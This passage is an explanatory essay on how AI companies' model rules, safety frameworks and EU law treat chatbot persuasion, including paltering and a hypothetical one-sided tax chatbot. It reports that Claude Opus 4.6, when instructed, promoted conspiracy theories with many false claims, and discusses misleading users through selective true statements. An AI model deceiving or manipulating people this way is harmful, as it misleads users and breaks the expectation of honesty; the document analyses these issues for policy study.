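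These patterns held for both true and false arguments, at least on average. They suggest that a course teaching people to distrust chatbots would make them resist corrections as well as lies. Teaching them to check the one or two claims that matter most to their decision, or to ask the chatbot for the best case on the other side, would be better. A second model could also check claims during the conversation, since the researchers' fact-checking was automatic, but it would have the same trouble with paltering.

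### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models

The large AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. To see what these documents cover, imagine a campaign's chatbot that gives voters 30 true claims for a new tax and none against it. The chatbot openly says it is an AI and supports the tax.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbade the company's models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups, and neither users nor developers could override this. The rule would prohibit a letter written to win over 32-year-old Black men on abortion but allow a persuasive speech for a candidate addressed to everyone.

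OpenAI applied the rule even to people who asked to be persuaded. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says who he plans to vote for and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

The tax chatbot would comply with that rule as long as it made the same case to every voter. The rule is poorly suited to limiting persuasive power, because in the 2025 experiments information about the user added far less persuasion than a prompt asking for facts did. It makes more sense as protection against messages that exploit someone's fears or insecurities.

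OpenAI also told its models never to steer users toward an agenda of the models' own, and it counted selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. The tax chatbot used these methods, but the rule didn't apply because the agenda was the campaign's. OpenAI also told its models to be objective by default, but developers could change that default. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibited political campaigning, so the company could have closed the campaign's account if it had noticed the chatbot.

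OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in practice, with the same red lines and nearly the same order of authority. One red line is that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity is still the default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess that someone wants one. In an example Mowshowitz quotes, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get a balanced account of a Supreme Court decision.

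Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should try to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It also says Claude should avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would rule out paltering. However, this standard applies only to what Claude sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay that a user has requested doesn't count as lying, because both sides know what it is. The tax chatbot falls between these two cases, because the campaign asked for one-sided arguments but the voter who reads them did not.

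These documents describe the companies' aims. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new rules. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories, it did so in 97% of conversations, and two-fifths of its supporting claims were false. That seems hard to reconcile with the constitution's standard of honesty.

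### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

Safety frameworks commit a company to extra precautions once a model becomes capable of severe harm. OpenAI at first included persuasion as one of four risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-level solutions, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the change downgraded mass manipulation and disinformation. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake given how persuasive models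 were becoming. A researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle the problem through terms of service, and added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release.

That last point has some merit, because a laboratory can test whether a model gives working instructions for a weapon, but the harm from persuasion depends on who uses the model, on whom, and for what. But the experiments on petitions, donations and conspiracy theories show that researchers can measure persuasive power itself fairly well. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

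Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. This could cover a model that only argues, because the threshold depends on what the model can achieve, not on whether it lies. But the tax chatbot alone would fall far short of causing harm that severe, and a framework of this kind governs the release of a model, so it does little to control any single conversation.

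### European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, or is meant to. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that used invented studies to talk diabetics out of taking insulin would probably meet all of these conditions. The tax chatbot probably wouldn't. It doesn't hide its aim or the fact that it is a chatbot, everything it tells voters is true, and a changed opinion about a tax isn't obviously a significant harm. The conspiracy experiments fall between the two. They clearly involved deception, but believing that the moon landing was a hoax may never lead to a harmful decision.

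The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and supports their ability to weigh it and choose freely. A system restricted to argument can meet this description, so the restriction helps its owner's legal position. The true but one-sided argument is again the hard case, because it may leave out something relevant. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will have to decide how much a persuader can omit.

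In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of that risk covers persuasion as well as deception, especially when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that could persuade a planning committee with true arguments might therefore need an assessment, even though using it that way would probably not break Article 5 of the Act.

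The code appears to have led OpenAI to bring the subject back into its formal risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, has risk tiers for the same four dangers, including harmful manipulation.
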